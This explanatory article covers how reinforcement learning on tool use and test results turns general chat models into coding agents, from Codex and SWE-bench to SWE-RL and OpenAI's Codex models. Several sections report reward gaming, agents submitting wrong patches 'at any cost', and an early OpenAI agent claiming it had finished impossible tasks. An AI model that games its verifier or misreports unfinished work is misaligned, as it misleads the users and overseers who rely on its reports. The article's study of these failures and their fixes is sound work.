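# How training on tool use and long coding sessions turns general language models into programming models

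## How tool use and test results become a training signal

A coding agent is a language model connected to programming tools. Given a bug report or feature request, it looks through a project's files, changes some of them, runs the project's tests, and continues until it finishes the job or its budget runs out. Most models used in these agents start as general chat models, which developers have trained to answer all kinds of requests but not yet to specialise in one field. They become strong programmers largely through a further round of training, in which the model attempts programming tasks with real tools, a program grades each attempt, and the training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. A coding specialist is a model, or a version of one, trained mainly for programming.

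### How a general chat model comes about

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model can then continue almost any text, but continuing text is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only pretraining, gave the right name but continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

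All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers or sessions token by token. Training on human preferences follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the chat model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In RL generally, the model tries tasks, and training makes the attempts that receive higher rewards more likely. Some developers also add a stage of continued pretraining before RL, in which the model does more text prediction on chosen material such as code.

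The balance between the stages of post-training has changed a great deal. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small final stage of RL on about 10,000 prompts, in which a program instead of a reward model checked whether the answer was right. For DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made this kind of RL famous in 2025, it took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Coding agents are trained in the same stage, which has since grown much larger.

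### One bug fix, step by step

In an invented but ordinary example, a hotel booking program charges a guest staying from 30 January to 2 February for two nights instead of three. The model receives the bug report, a description of the tools it may use and some general instructions.

A language model can only produce text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as read a file or run a command. A program called the harness supplies the model's tools and instructions. It finds each tool call in the model's text, runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then continues writing. Lambert shows the harness's core loop in under ten lines of code. The loop sends the conversation to the model and stops if the reply contains no tool call. Otherwise, it runs each call, appends the results and repeats.

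The model first uses a tool call to read the file billing.py. The code there subtracts the day of arrival from the day of departure and adds 30 if the result is negative. For this guest, that gives 2 − 30 + 30 = 2. In its first edit, the model replaces the added 30 with the actual length of the month of arrival, 31 days for January, and the answer becomes 3. The model then writes two tests, one for the reported stay and one for a stay from 15 January to 15 March 2026, and has the harness run them. The second test fails because the code returns 0 nights instead of 59. Both dates fall on the fifteenth, so the difference is zero and the code doesn't apply the correction. With the failure message now in the conversation, the model rewrites the calculation to subtract one full date from the other, runs the tests again, and ends the session once both pass.

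A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, including every message, tool call and tool result. It takes place in an environment, which contains an isolated copy of the code repository, a task, the software needed to run the code and a way to grade the result. Isolation keeps bad commands from doing harm outside the environment and lets every attempt start from the same state. The available tools vary. In the bug-fixing part of *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training models to use tools, the agent has only a shell and must read, search, edit and test by typing commands. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a specialized coding model from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, lists separate tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the code and the web.

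The two tests that the model wrote helped it do its work, but they did not produce a score. The score comes from the verifier, the general term for whatever grades a rollout. It can be a set of tests, a written rubric or another model. Once the agent has finished, the verifier in *MCP-Universe RL* uses the same container to run tests that the agent has not seen. *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for training software agents, describes a common rule in which the reward is 1 if the change passes two sets of tests and 0 otherwise. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the fix and should now pass, like a check on the January guest. The "pass-to-pass" tests already passed before the fix and check that it has not broken anything else, such as the bills for stays within one month.

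### From a score to a change in the model

Many developers begin by recording good sessions and training the model to copy them. The quality of the recordings matters a lot. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a study of small models that use tools on hard reasoning problems, compared two kinds of example session. One kind was written-out reasoning with some steps replaced by tool calls. The other was real sessions recorded from start to finish, including failed steps and recoveries. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged under 4 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition after SFT on the edited reasoning, and about 30 percent after SFT on the real sessions.

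Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, that copying fixed examples often teaches a model too little about exploring, recovering from errors and adapting over a long task. A model's own mistakes soon lead it into situations that the recorded examples don't contain, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains it in those situations. When *MCP-Universe RL* applied RL to everyday chores in shopping and banking applications, the model's success rate rose only from about 0.48 to about 0.55, but its responses became five times as long as it learned to check the state of each application before acting.

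The basic tool of this training is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the RL name for the model seen as a chooser of actions. Slightly simplified from Lambert's version, the update is:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a (the text it wrote) in situation s (everything in the conversation up to then). The term ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make that text more likely. A is a single number that measures how well the attempt went. Training moves θ slightly in that direction if A is positive, in the opposite direction if A is negative, and not at all if A is zero. The formula doesn't include a correct solution, so the policy gradient needs only the model's own attempts and a grade for each, rather than the answers to copy that SFT requires.

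The simplest choice for A is the raw score. But if scores are 0 or 1, failed attempts contribute nothing, and the update depends heavily on chance in a few samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected score on the task, makes the updates much less noisy and, as Lambert shows, leaves their average direction unchanged. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout scored than other attempts at the same task. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an extra model that learns to predict scores. That model is typically as large as the one being trained, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't need the extra model. It uses the average score of several attempts at the same task as the baseline.

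For the hotel bug, a group of four might turn out like this, with an average score of 0.25:

| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts full dates; every hidden test passes | 1 | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 |
| Stops after the first edit; long stays remain wrong | 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Changes the text of the invoice and leaves the calculation alone | 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Keeps rewriting its own tests until the budget runs out | 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

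The update makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely, and the success has three times the weight of each failure. Failures like the one in the last row occur in real training. Early in its RL training, the model in *SWE-Master* ran out of tokens or turns in about 20 percent of rollouts, often because it kept writing and revising tests without ever submitting a fix.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the successful attempt also opened a file it didn't need, that step gets the same +0.75 as the decisive edit. Useful steps are reinforced more than useless ones only over many groups, because they appear more often in successful attempts. Separating the two becomes harder as sessions stretch to hundreds of steps. The complete algorithm also limits each update so that one batch of rollouts cannot change the model too much.

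The simplest form of the method only subtracts the mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences. Suppose all four attempts pass the tests, but one loses a hundredth of a point for untidy style, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Subtracting the mean gives tiny advantages, +0.0025 for the first three and −0.0075 for the fourth. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about +0.58 and −1.73, as large as in a group with one pass and three failures. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this effect as its reason for leaving the division out. But Lambert points out that the division also strengthens the signal from hard tasks on which only one attempt succeeded, and those may be the tasks most worth learning from.

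### Why difficulty matters

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from these attempts, and the computing time is wasted. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) deals with this by collecting rollouts with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updating the model only when there are enough of them.

Groups of attempts provide a signal less often when a task is very hard or very easy for the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of four contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 87.5 percent of groups at p = 0.5, but less than 19 percent at p = 0.05. Using sixteen attempts raises the figure at p = 0.05 to 56 percent, but each task then requires four times as many attempts. Many developers therefore filter their tasks before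 training. Lambert describes the usual method, in which the starting model attempts each task, say, sixteen times, and developers keep the tasks it solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

How difficult training problems should be depends on the model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on the same 30,000 problems with the same algorithm. The newer one improved steadily, while the older one's average reward stayed near zero. The older model began to learn after the researchers had it try every problem eight times, removed those it solved always or never, and rebalanced the rest to suit it. Such filtering cannot help when a model can solve hardly any of the tasks. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide based on failed training runs, Verma (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model remained stable but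 did not learn from RL on bugs in whole repositories. Verma turns instead to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores each token of the student's own attempts, so the student can learn even from failed ones.

### What the model learns from and what it only reads

A rollout is one long sequence of tokens, only some of which the model wrote. In the hotel example, the model wrote the tool calls, the edits and the two tests. The bug report, the contents of billing.py and the line "expected 59 nights, got 0" came from outside the model. Training adjusts the model only on the tokens the model wrote and uses the rest as context.

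The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the model's probability for each token it wrote and the environment's probability for each output it sent back. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The model's parameters, θ, don't affect how the environment, such as a test runner, behaves, so the environment's terms have a gradient of zero and drop out. Training code has to enforce this with a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count toward the loss. Lambert explains that without the mask, the model would also learn to predict the output of its tools, when the goal is for it to call them and use what they return.

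A mask can also remove an entire rollout. *SWE-Master* does this when the container fails, because that failure is not evidence about the quality of the fix.

Masked tokens still take up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a long test log can fill much of it. Some harnesses then replace the earlier part of the session with a summary so the work can continue, a step called compaction.

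### Where the feedback comes from

The policy gradient works the same way whatever produces the score. For coding models, the main sources of the score are human preferences, test results and signals from real users.

Human preferences can cover qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. But a reward model trained on them only approximates what people like. According to Lambert, when training optimizes too hard for the reward model's score, the score typically keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. For a long time, the cost of collecting comparisons, with data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, also kept open research groups from using this method.

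Programming suits RL well in large part because a computer can run tests millions of times without human judgment. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes reward design as reducing complex aims, such as correctness, efficiency, security and readability, to a single number. A pass-or-fail test suite mostly measures correctness. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, point out that tests cannot rank two attempts that both pass or both fail, and that someone has to write good tests. They trained a model to grade rollouts without running any code, and RL with its scores improved their coding agents. They also found that two graders almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts could give very different results as a source of reward in RL, so a developer cannot judge a grader by that skill alone.

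Users give feedback, often without meaning to, when they accept or reject a model's suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. They wanted it to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was at least 25 percent. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.25. The actual model was trained this way with a more elaborate reward. It made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often.

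Whole sessions give vaguer training signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues turned user reactions to Cursor's Composer agent into rewards, in cycles as short as five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The gains were small, and they report that the signal is noisy enough to need very large batches. They use real reactions anyway because simulated environments reproduce users poorly: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

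### What the model is fitted to

In the broad sense, aligning a model means fitting its behaviour to what people want. RL on test results aligns the model with something much narrower, a verifier's judgement on one kind of task. How closely the two agree depends on how fully the tests capture what the user wants.

The tests for the hotel bug capture much of what the owner wants, because they check that the bills are correct. But another attempt could subtract full dates, as the successful one did, and also rename half the functions in the billing code. If the renaming broke no test, that attempt would also score 1, though most owners would reject it. Tests can also reject good solutions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* argues that public coding benchmarks assume a narrow set of correct solutions, and so either penalise valid alternatives or spell out the task in unnatural detail. The median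 task description in those benchmarks is between 1,185 and 3,055 characters long. In Cursor's own benchmark, which comes from its engineers' real sessions, the median is 390, and much of the work is finding out what the person meant.

A coding model can pass hidden tests in repositories it was never trained on and still produce work that its user would not accept. This problem differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training tasks and does worse on new ones. Lambert considers RL on mathematics answers and unit tests fairly robust against over-optimisation. That seems right for self-contained exercises, but it is less safe to assume for long sessions in a real repository, where a model has many more ways to game the reward, meaning to score well on the verifier without doing what the task's author intended.

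One remedy is to reward more than correctness. For Composer 2, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. During RL, the model also developed habits that Cursor had not foreseen. It began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Long comments don't make tests fail, so Cursor watched for such habits during training and added further rewards when they appeared.

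## From copying code to being graded by tests, 2021 to 2025

The first language models built for programming learned almost entirely by predicting the next token of public code, and their developers used tests mainly to measure the result. By 2025, developers were also using test results in training, and the projects that built tasks for this training changed what counts as a programming problem for a model.

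### Codex and the belief in more code

OpenAI's 2021 Codex is the clearest example of the older approach. (OpenAI reused the name from 2025 for codex-1 and its successors, which are different models.) In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, which hosts millions of software projects. To test the models, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems. For each problem, the model is given a function's name and a description of what it should do. The model then writes the function, and an average of 7.7 tests check it. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones.

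Codex solved 28.8 percent of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt at each. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. GPT-J, an open model whose training text was 8 percent GitHub code, solved 11.4 percent. These results suggested that models learn to code by training on a lot of it, and that larger models learn more from it.

Chen and colleagues had also expected that starting from a general language model would help, since the problems are in English. Models that started from GPT-3 did learn faster than models trained from scratch, but they ended up no better at writing single functions, possibly because the code dataset was so large.

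Two other results in the same work look more important now. First, Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of the problems in one attempt, but 77.5 percent when it had 100 attempts and the tests picked out a correct one. The model could often solve problems that it usually got wrong, and RL later exploited that gap. Second, when a description chained simple operations together, each additional one cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. That weakness mostly doesn't show up in HumanEval's short functions, but it does in work on a real repository.

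### Real bug reports, and tools to work on them

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced invented exercises with 2,294 real issues from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Issues are bug reports or feature requests filed by users. Programmers answer them with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The project's own tests then grade the patch.

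The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent. A keyword search chose which files it saw, and it wrote its patch in one go without running anything. The average project had 438,000 lines of code outside its tests, and the average human solution changed 33 of them. Claude 2 still solved only 4.8 percent when it received exactly the files that the human had edited, so finding the right place was only part of the difficulty. Jimenez and colleagues also tried the established remedy of training models to reproduce human patches. They trained two Code Llama models on patches from 37 other projects, and the larger one solved 0.70 percent.

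A better harness helped much more, without any training. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks in three setups. The model solved 2.67 percent of the tasks with files chosen by keyword search and no tools, 11 percent with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18 percent with a small set of commands designed for language models. These commands show 100 lines of a file at a time, return short search results, and replace a range of lines in one step. The edit command also rejects edits that would break the syntax.

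Small choices in this design had large effects. Without the special edit command the score fell to 10.3 percent, and without the syntax check to 15 percent. A search tool that showed matches one at a time, like the search box in a human's editor, lowered it to 12 percent, which was worse than having no search tool (15.7 percent). With this tool, the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget. A score on such a benchmark therefore measures the model and the harness together. Yang and colleagues also tried open models of the time, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and found that they performed poorly in this setting, so good tools alone were not enough to make a model a capable agent.

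These scores are now out of date. HumanEval left little room for improvement by 2024, when Yang and colleagues put the best score at 94.4 percent. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists SWE-bench's faults as overly specific tests, vague descriptions and environments that were hard to set up. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team responded in 2024 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked, and most results from 2025 use it. Verified has since fallen out of use as a measure of the strongest models. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), Verified's successors include SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 public and generally harder problems, and SWE-Bench Multilingual, with 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

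### How a past change becomes an environment

SWE-bench had a second use that outlasted its scores, because the procedure that produces test questions can also produce training tasks. It works like this:

1. Choose a merged pull request that resolves an issue and also changes the project's tests.
2. Split it into a test patch, with the changes to test files, and a solution patch, with everything else.
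3. Restore the commit (the saved version of the code) on which the programmer based the pull request.
4. Install the right version of the programming language and of every library the project needs. The SWE-bench team worked out these installations by hand, one for each release of a project. Later teams put the result in a container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on any machine.
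5. Apply the test patch alone, run the tests and record the results.
6. Apply the solution patch as well, run the tests again and record the results.
7. Compare the two records to find the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Discard the task if it has no fail-to-pass test.

The agent then receives the issue and the old code, while the solution and the new tests stay hidden. Jimenez and colleagues lost about half of their candidate tasks when they tried to install and run them. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the human solution had introduced, because a model can't predict the function's name.

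*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) prints one small task in full. It comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry, which stores large datasets in blocks called shards. A user reported that the function get_shape still gives the old size after a program replaces a shard with a smaller one. In the user's example, the program removes one of a dataset's 10 rows and saves the rest, but get_shape returns 10 instead of 9.

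The human solution adds one line that sets a flag called legacy_metadata to True whenever a program replaces a shard. The test patch adds a new file with one test that repeats the user's steps and checks for 9 rows. This test fails on the old commit and passes with the extra line, so it becomes the task's only fail-to-pass test.

The list of pass-to-pass tests is empty because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request touched, and here that file was new, so it contained no older tests. An agent that repaired get_shape but broke an unrelated part of the library would still receive the full reward. The quality of a reward can therefore depend heavily on where a programmer put a test, although the typical SWE-bench task is better protected, with a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests.

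### From hundreds of tasks to tens of thousands

SWE-bench kept 2,294 of some 93,000 pull requests, enough to grade models but not to train them. SWE-Gym, which Pan and colleagues released at the end of 2024, was the first open collection of environments for training software agents. SWE-smith, by Yang and colleagues in 2025, starts with a Python project whose tests pass and introduces faults until some of those tests fail, so it doesn't need a suitable pull request for every task. R2E-Gym, from Jain and colleagues in the same year, also generated environments programmatically and combined different kinds of verifier. The first version of SWE-rebench automated the collection of real changes and reached 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories.

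Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the automation to 20 programming languages. Their count of what remained after each filter shows where the material goes:

| Filter | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 |
| Changes some tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| Repository active enough to be worth installing | 583,809 |
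| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Issue clear enough, according to three language models | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

A coding agent handled installation, the hardest step to automate. The agent reads the repository, tries to install the software, looks at the errors and tries again. On 103 tasks with known correct installations, a fixed sequence of prompts succeeded 12 percent of the time. The best agent succeeded 27 percent of the time, or 63 percent when given ten attempts per task. In the full run, the agent had one attempt per repository and succeeded with about a fifth of them. The model use for this would have cost about $1,900 at commercial prices. Building and checking the containers took 26,400 hours of machine time, and the finished containers fill 26 terabytes.

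A collection this large will include some bad tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models on 300 of the tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 25.2 percent. Some failures were the models' fault, but others came from tests that required a particular name the issue never mentioned, or from issues that relied on a web page the agent could not open. A language model flagged tasks with such problems, and these proved much harder to solve. With three attempts, GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, solved 34 percent of a sample of clean tasks and 6 percent of a similar sample of flagged ones. Training on the flagged tasks would often punish a model for correct work. Badertdinov and colleagues did not use RL to train a model on the collection, so the evidence that it is useful for RL comes from these indirect checks.

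### Copying successful sessions, or learning from every score

A developer with such environments can let a model attempt the tasks, keep the sessions that pass the tests, and use SFT to train a model to reproduce them. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym were all used to train models this way, and in each case a stronger model supplied sessions. With RL, the same tests let the model learn from its failed attempts as well.

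Research on tool use in general followed the same order. Hu and colleagues date the prompting of unchanged models to 2022 and 2023, SFT to 2023 and 2024, and the rise of RL to 2024 onward. But the methods remain complementary. *Post-Training Large Language Models as Software Engineering Agents*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares three kinds of task and concludes that the best combination depends on how easily a program can check the result, how much exploration the task needs and what data exist. The thesis uses RL for fixing bugs in whole repositories, where tests show clearly whether a fix works.

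### SWE-RL: a reward for resembling the human patch

In February 2025, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta used RL on real bug fixes without building any containers (*SWE-RL*). They considered it impractical to run the tests of so many projects, so they compared the model's patch with the human-written one as text. A reply in the wrong format scored −1, and any other reply scored between 0 and 1 depending on how similar the two patches were.

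Training started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, and used problems from about 11 million filtered pull requests. For each problem, the model received an issue, the full text of the files that the pull request changed, and some related files that it did not change. The model had no tools and wrote its reasoning and edits in a single reply. Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 819,000 attempts over 1,600 steps.

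For the DeepChem bug, such a reward can score a wrong repair above a correct one. If a model writes the human's line but sets the flag to False, the bug remains, yet Python's standard comparison function, which Wei and colleagues used, rates the two lines as 87 percent alike. A correct repair that updated the recorded size directly would share much less text with the human's and score lower. Chen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that text similarity is a poor way to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

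The training worked all the same. Wei and colleagues tested single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, with the right files supplied:

| Model | Replies in the correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4 percent must come from learning the format, since the original model got it wrong seven times out of eight. The comparison with SFT is more informative because both trained models started from the same Llama model, drew on the same pull requests and wrote equally well-formed edits, yet the RL version's solve rate was 5.2 percentage points higher. The similarity score was also more practical than rewarding only exact copies of the human patch. When Wei and colleagues tried that stricter rule, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training because there are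 too many ways to write a fix.

The 41 percent score usually quoted for SWE-RL measures the model combined with a separate procedure for choosing among its patches. The model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and the procedure chose one by running tests, including some that the model had written. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6 percent.

RL on bug fixes did not damage the model's other abilities, while SFT damaged some. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 63.2 percent, the SFT version 54.0 and the RL version 73.7. Most of that gap again came from answer format, and with more lenient grading the scores were 70.9, 71.7 and 73.7. RL produced a larger gain on a test of predicting a program's input, from 60.5 to 71.6 percent, but SFT also produced most of that gain.

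### The 2025 long-context study: a reward for passing tests

In August 2025, Golubev and colleagues, most of them at the cloud company Nebius, trained a model that received the results of its actions, which SWE-RL's model never did. They began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open general chat model from Alibaba, and ran it in a harness modelled on SWE-agent. They selected 7,249 tasks from the first SWE-rebench, leaving out unclear issues, very large changes and tests whose results varied over 50 runs.

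The training had three stages. In the first, the original model attempted every task ten times, and one round of SFT on its 6,548 successful sessions taught it mainly to use the tools correctly. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, doesn't require a stronger model. The second stage was RL, with sessions of up to 65,000 tokens and 40 turns. The third doubled both limits and kept only 2,028 harder tasks, dropping those the model usually solved and those it had never solved.

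| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, May 2025 | New tasks, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After RL, 65,000 tokens | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After RL, 131,000 tokens | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Each figure is the average success rate of a single attempt. The May and June tasks were not in the training set, but much of the gain up to the third row carries over to them. Scores rose 22.0 points on the May tasks and 16.6 on the June tasks, compared with 24.3 on Verified. The last stage added 3.3 points on Verified, but the changes on the May and June tasks are within the margin of error.

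Practice with the format does not seem to explain all of the improvement. The original model solved 31 percent of Verified tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. The final model solved more than 31 percent with one attempt per task, and 58.4 percent with ten.

Golubev and colleagues trained the agent with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO skips attempts with zero advantage, gives every token in a batch equal weight, so that long sessions count for more, and leaves more room to raise the probability of an action than to lower it. It also penalises length. The reward was 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, minus a penalty that grew steadily after the tenth turn and reached 1 at the turn limit. In the first RL stage, the limit was 40 turns, so a success after 25 turns earned 0.5 and a success on turn 40 earned nothing, the same as giving up early. A later stage raised the limit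 to 80 turns, which increased the reward for a success on turn 40 to 0.57. Golubev and colleagues found that sessions grew much longer in this later stage and suggest that the agent was reasoning more deeply about harder tasks. The softer penalty may be part of the reason.

They also report two mistakes that are easy to make. Some teams discard sessions that run past the context window, to keep noise out of the reward. But in many of these sessions the agent is repeating itself, and a model that never receives a bad score for looping may do it more. The other mistake came from a software update that silently turned on a filter, which stopped the model from choosing its less likely tokens during attempts. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten rounds. The formula for updating the model assumes that attempts follow the model's own probabilities, and with the filter on they did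 not. Performance recovered once the team switched the filter off.

### Improvement without a stronger model to copy

Golubev and colleagues collected results for other agents on SWE-bench Verified. The models and harnesses differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable:

| Agent | Before | After | Copied a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 32B | 7.0% | 20.6% | Yes |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | 7.0% | 34.4% | Yes |
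| SWE-smith, 32B | 14.3% | 40.2% | Yes |
| SkyRL-Agent, 14B | 18.0% | 21.6% | No |
| Golubev and colleagues, 72B | 11.4% | 39.0% | No |
| DeepSWE, 32B | 23.0% | 42.2% | No |

RL did not clearly produce higher scores than imitation. SWE-smith's model reached 40.2 percent by imitation, and SkyRL-Agent gained little from RL. But with RL, a developer no longer needed access to a better programmer than the model being trained. That matters most at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to copy.

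The results also revise the lesson of 2021. The three agents that copied a stronger model started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which was specialised in code, while the other three started from general models. By 2025, general models had read a great deal of code in pretraining, so reading code still mattered. But the general model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct more than tripled its score by acting on repositories and receiving grades. In the same harness, it scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has about nine times as many parameters and scored 39.6 percent. A newer general model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, already scored higher than both, at 46.9 percent.

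Golubev and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when the patch is unlikely to be right. The agent earns no more for reporting that it could not find the bug than for submitting a wrong fix, so the training gives it no reason to learn when to stop. A benchmark score does not reveal the habit this training left.

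## Separate coding models from the large labs, May 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI found the same behavior in its own coding agent. When testers gave an early version an impossible task, such as changing code that didn't exist, it often reported that it had done the job. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how the company trained against this by altering real environments and generating artificial ones in which, for example, a file the task depended on was missing. During RL, OpenAI penalized the model when its results did not match its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging that something was missing or uncertain. In 85 percent of artificial test cases of this kind, the model correctly reported that it could not finish the task, up from 15 percent before the training.

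That model was codex-1, the first in a line of coding specialists that OpenAI made from its general models and released under separate names:

| Release | Model | Starting model | Training that OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | codex-1 | o3 | RL on real coding tasks; honest reports of unfinished work |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | RL on building whole projects, adding features and tests, debugging, refactoring and code review |
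| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | An update of OpenAI's general reasoning model | Pull requests, code review, web pages and questions about code; work in Windows; sessions with conflicting edits by a simulated user |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Conflicting edits again; otherwise mostly a list of improved skills |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | None named; OpenAI says it combines the strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 | Conflicting edits again; finding security flaws in software |

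The line also included smaller models and GPT-5.1-Codex, which Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model built for long-running tasks* describes as a version of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcements name kinds of tasks but not the number of environments, the RL algorithm or the reward formula, so outsiders could not repeat the training as they could with SWE-RL.

### What o3 lacked

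In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Codex Team*, Hanson Wang, a researcher who worked on codex-1, describes the model as o3 with additional reinforcement fine-tuning. He says OpenAI's reasoning models were already very good at programming contests but often wrote code that a professional engineer wouldn't merge. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compares o3 to a gifted contest programmer fresh out of college, and the extra training to the first three years in a job.

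OpenAI reports that, after the extra training, codex-1 fixed about as many bugs on SWE-bench as the version of o3 announced in December 2024. It says the added data emphasised safety and a human-like coding style. *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes codex-1's patches as consistently cleaner than o3's and ready for human review, but SWE-bench cannot test this claim because it grades patches only as pass or fail.

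### The aims behind GPT-5-Codex

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) lists the same three training aims for GPT-5-Codex as for codex-1: writing code that closely matches human style and preferences for pull requests, following instructions precisely, and running tests repeatedly until they pass.

Embiricos says that matching human pull requests involves writing a good title and description, following the style of the surrounding project, and providing evidence that the change was tested. Needless renaming, like that in the hotel example, makes a reviewer read hundreds of changed lines to find the few that matter. OpenAI has not disclosed who or what graded style during training. The instructions in its harness also encourage code that resembles human work. Willison (2025), in *6 posts tagged “gpt-codex”*, quotes an instruction for GPT-5-Codex to add comments rarely, and only to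 code that a reader would otherwise have to puzzle out.

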